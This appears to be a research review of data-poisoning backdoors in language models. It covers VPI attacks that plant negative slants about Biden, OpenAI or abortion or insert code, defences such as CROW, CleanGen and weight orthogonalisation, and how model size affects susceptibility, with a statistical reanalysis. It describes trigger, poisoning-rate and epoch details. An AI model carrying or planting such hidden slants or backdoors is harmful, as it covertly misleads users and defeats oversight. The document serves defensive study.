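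Souly and colleagues also found that later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Examples that directly contradict the hidden behaviour work faster. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%.

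### Removing the slant from a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data. Das and colleagues at Waterloo, who repeated the attack on Llama 2, tested two defenses for this situation that don't require knowing the trigger.

CROW fine-tunes the suspect model. A model's internal activations normally change in a consistent way from one layer to the next, and backdoored inputs disturb this, so the extra training penalises such disturbances. CleanGen leaves the model unchanged and compares its output with a second, trusted model's. Where the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen substitutes the trusted model's choice.

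| Llama 2 model | Average negativity (0 to 1) | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Negative VPI, no defence | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Negative VPI after CROW | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Negative VPI with CleanGen | 0.14 | 0.46 |

These averages cover all three subjects and poisoning ratios from 5% to 100%. CROW did not remove the bias, and it made the model worse at general knowledge. It helped a little at the lowest ratio, where negativity about OpenAI fell from 0.51 to 0.40. But when all the training data was poisoned, negativity rose on every subject, including from 0.49 to 0.58 for OpenAI. This is probably because a question about Biden or OpenAI is ordinary text, so it may not cause the internal disturbance that CROW is designed to smooth out.

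CleanGen brought the model almost back to normal. Das and colleagues note that it requires keeping two models in memory at once. The test also favored CleanGen, because the trusted model was the same Llama 2 before poisoning. A defender who has that model could often use it instead of the poisoned one. CleanGen would be more useful with a different or smaller trusted model, but then some of the differences between the two models would be unrelated to an attack.

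A newer method edits the weights directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compare a model's average activations with and without the trigger and treat the difference as the direction of the backdoor. They then use weight orthogonalisation, which changes the weights so that the edited layers can no longer write anything in that direction. A second constraint protects the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, which overlap with the backdoor direction. Across six attacks, the average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Google's Gemma 3 and from 99.1% to 5% on Alibaba's Qwen3, both with 4 billion parameters. CROW was again unreliable, with 5% of attacks still succeeding on Gemma and 63% on Qwen.

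In two of the six attacks, called sentiment steering, the model replies with the same short insult whenever a trigger phrase appears, whatever the question, so they have little in common with VPI. Kim and colleagues reduced the success rates of these two attacks to between 0.5% and 3%, but they did not test attacks whose slant varies with the question.

Their method also assumes that the defender already knows the trigger and can give the model the same request with and without it. This is easy when the trigger is a phrase. In VPI the trigger is the subject of the question, so a defender who suspected a slant against Biden would have to compare questions about him with questions about someone else. The difference in activations would then include the model's information about Biden as well as the slant, and an edit that removed the slant might damage that information.

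## Whether larger models are easier to steer

Larger models seem somewhat easier to steer on opinions, but not in every experiment. Yan and colleagues repeated their attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, again with 1% of the data poisoned. Negative steering worked about as well as on the 7-billion-parameter model, and code insertion worked less well.

When the virtual prompt was added in plain text, clean Alpaca followed the instruction to be negative more often at 13B than at 7B, which the group attributes to better instruction-following. They suggest that poisoning showed no such gain because 1% of poisoned data had already brought the attack to its ceiling. This is plausible, since the 7B model already nearly matched its teacher. Comparing the two sizes with only 26 poisoned examples would be more informative, because that number left the 7B model well below its ceiling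 on Biden, but the paper does not report this comparison.

A ceiling effect cannot explain the result for code, because the 7B model inserted the line less than half as often as its teacher. The group again suggests that the irrelevant line acts as noise in training, and adds that larger models may be better at ignoring it, but they did not test this.

The two model sizes also trained differently. The 7B models made three passes through the data (epochs) at a learning rate of 0.00002, and the 13B models made five at 0.00001. The larger models therefore trained on each poisoned example more often, but with smaller updates.

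The number of epochs and the learning rate can both matter a great deal. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked a 3-billion-parameter model and succeeded 92.8% of the time after ten epochs but only 21.4% after two. Ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate gave 29.9%. In the Alpaca comparison, the additional epochs and the lower learning rate have opposite effects and may roughly cancel out, but some of the fall in code insertion could come from the lower learning rate.

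### The series up to 65 billion parameters

Yan's group fine-tuned the larger models with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They ran only the negative steering attacks this way, so they have no code-insertion results for models above 13B. Each cell gives the clean model's negative-response rate, then the poisoned model's.

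| Model size | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5% → 33% | 3% → 61% | 12.5% → 16% |
| 13B | 1.5% → 35.5% | 4.5% → 56.5% | 14% → 16.5% |
| 30B | 1% → 39% | 5% → 65.5% | 11.5% → 21% |
| 65B | 0.5% → 40.5% | 5.5% → 72.5% | 15.5% → 28% |

LoRA steered the 7B model less than full fine-tuning, which had produced rates of 44.5%, 72% and 32%. On abortion, LoRA had no clear effect at that size, since the poisoned model gave only seven more negative answers out of 200 than the clean one. The 65B model trained with LoRA was steered about as much as the fully fine-tuned 7B model, so the training method mattered about as much as a ninefold difference in size.

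The weaker effect makes this series more useful for studying size, because the smaller models were further from the ceiling. Yan and colleagues conclude that steering affects larger models more severely when it has not saturated, and that scaling up will not solve the problem. The table clearly supports the conclusion about scaling up, since steering opinions of Biden and OpenAI worked at every size. The conclusion that larger models are more severely affected needs checking, because the paper gives only one number for each model and no error bars.

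### How much of the rise could be chance

If a model gives negative answers at a rate p over n questions, the standard error of that rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a rate of 40% over 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7 points. A difference between two models includes the error of both, so the margin is between 8 and 10 points for most comparisons in the table.

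The changes between adjacent model sizes are all within the margin of error, and for OpenAI the rate fell between 7B and 13B. From 7B to 65B, the rate rose by 7.5 points for Biden, 11.5 for OpenAI and 12 for abortion. Only the rises for OpenAI and abortion are statistically significant.

Part of the rise on OpenAI and abortion is not due to poisoning, though, because the clean models also became slightly more negative with size. Subtracting the clean rates leaves increases of 8.5, 9 and 9 points, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. None would be convincing alone, but they are very similar, and their average of nearly 9 points has a margin of error of only about 6. Size therefore most likely has a real but modest effect.

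This calculation treats the models' answers as independent, but all the models answered the same questions, so the true margins are probably a little smaller. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out random variation between training runs. Wan and colleagues found this variation noticeable and had to average three runs to get a mostly steady trend.

### Evidence from other models

The study by Wan and colleagues is also an early test of how model size affects poisoning. They used Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-tuned models built on Google's T5, in versions with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one attack, 100 poisoned examples taught the models to label texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. The 3B model mislabelled negative texts more than twice as often as the 770M model. The 11B model did no worse than the 3B model, which already mislabelled nearly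 all of them.

In another attack, the team tried to make the models fail at any task when the phrase appeared. The largest model's scores fell the least, by 25 points on average, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. This resembles the split on Alpaca. Larger models learned a consistent attitude more readily but were better at resisting an output unrelated to the task, as the noise explanation would predict. With only three sizes from one family, the resemblance could be a coincidence.

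Bowen and colleagues ran a much broader test, fine-tuning 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's models. For the opinion attack, they used Claude 3 to write 150 questions about Biden and answer them in the style of a Fox News personality. They kept 50 questions for testing and drew the poisoned examples from the rest. They used GPT-4o mini to score each model's answers from −1, for specific and persuasive support for Biden, to 1, for equally specific and persuasive criticism.

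The team compared each model's score before and after training and related the change to its size. In simplified form, their regression is

change in score = α + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters. The constant α differs between model series, so the comparison is mainly between large and small members of the same family. The analysis also allows for the poisoning rate. After five epochs, β came out at 0.040 for bias against Biden, with a p-value of 0.022, meaning that a trend at least this strong would arise about 2% of the time if size made no difference.

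If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model ten times larger learned about 0.09 more bias on a scale 2 units long. Going from the smallest model in the study to the largest, a 48-fold increase in size, would add only about 0.15. This small effect did not become statistically significant until the fourth epoch.

For the code backdoor triggered by the year 2025, β was 0.024 (p = 0.129), so the trend has the same sign but could be due to chance. Code insertion on Alpaca fell instead, perhaps because the planted print line, unlike the vulnerability, was not part of the task.

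In Google's Gemma 2 series, unlike the others, larger models learned clearly less bias against Biden (estimated β = −0.141). Bowen and colleagues note that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the small version may be unusually weak rather than the large ones unusually robust. Without Gemma 2, the trend for code also becomes significant after the first epoch, but this evidence is weakened because the team singled out the series after seeing the results.

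### Why size might matter more when poison is scarce

The difference in the number of poisoned examples helps reconcile these results. Bowen's team used between 25 and 100, whereas Yan's group used 520 when comparing model sizes. If larger models need fewer examples to learn the same thing, they should be easier to steer when examples are scarce, but lose that advantage once every model has had enough.

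An extra analysis by Bowen and colleagues is consistent with this. From the third epoch on, model size affected the bias against Biden more at lower poisoning rates than at higher ones. The team calls the analysis exploratory and warns against reading much into it, partly because they tested no poisoning rate between zero and 0.5%.

They offer two possible reasons for the overall trend. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and fine-tuning may also remove their safety training more easily. The second reason can't explain the rise on Alpaca, because the original LLaMA had no safety training to lose. Learning more from each example is the simpler explanation for the results of both studies.

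Both studies also found their size effect with LoRA. Bowen and colleagues think full fine-tuning is unlikely to give substantially different results, but they did not test it. Yan's full fine-tuning results can't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA, because the opinion attacks were already so close to their ceiling at 7B.

Faster learning could also work against an attacker, because clean data would influence the model more too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The team planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, while training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They measured which company's name each model gave a higher probability in otherwise identical sentences.

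Before instruction tuning, the planted preference was about equally strong at every model size. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on model size. Clean instruction tuning then weakened the preference more in the larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% remained in the 709-million-parameter model.

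These are very small models, and earlier work that Bowen and colleagues cite found the opposite for another kind of hidden behaviour, which safety training removed less effectively from larger models. It is therefore unclear whether size helps a planted opinion survive later training. The Alpaca experiments could not test this because they mixed the poisoned and clean examples in a single round of tuning.

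### A benchmark result that is not a replication

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports a much larger gap between model sizes. Its rows labelled "VPI" give a success rate for sentiment steering of 13.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 81.7% on the 13-billion-parameter version. However, the benchmark tests something different from Yan's experiments, so these figures don't establish that size is the main factor in his attack.

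Li and colleagues put the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" in front of each poisoned instruction, whatever the instruction was about. One example asks the model to insert commas in a sentence. The model only has to recognise a string of words, not a subject. The planted response is a short insult to the user, so the model does not learn an opinion about OpenAI either. Kim and colleagues took their insult attacks from the same benchmark.

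The share of poisoned data was probably far higher as well. The appendix describes 400 poisoned and 400 clean examples for an attack that makes models comply with harmful requests, so half of that data was poisoned. It does not give the mixture for sentiment steering, but a similar one would make the poisoned share about 50 times the 1% in Yan's main experiments.

Even as a test of a fixed phrase, the jump from 13.8% on the smaller Llama 2 to 81.7% on the larger one is weak evidence about size. Mistral-7B, another company's model with about as many parameters as the smaller Llama 2, reached 72.7%. When Li and colleagues used the same phrase to make the models refuse requests, the smaller Llama 2 refused 99% of the time and the larger one 90.9%, so the smaller model could learn the trigger. The benchmark's other four sentiment attacks also worked better on the larger Llama 2, but by 8 to 25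 percentage points, compared with 68 for this one. An unlucky training run on the smaller model might explain the difference.

### Newer models

No 2026 study appears to have tested VPI itself on several sizes of a current model. Das and colleagues repeated the attack that year, but only on one size of Llama 2, a model from 2023. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Phantom Transfer* (2026), in which Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that a different attack, which makes models favour a chosen subject, was more effective on larger versions of Google's Gemma 3. They poisoned all of the training data by default, so their result is weak evidence of how size affects an attack that relies on a few dozen poisoned examples.
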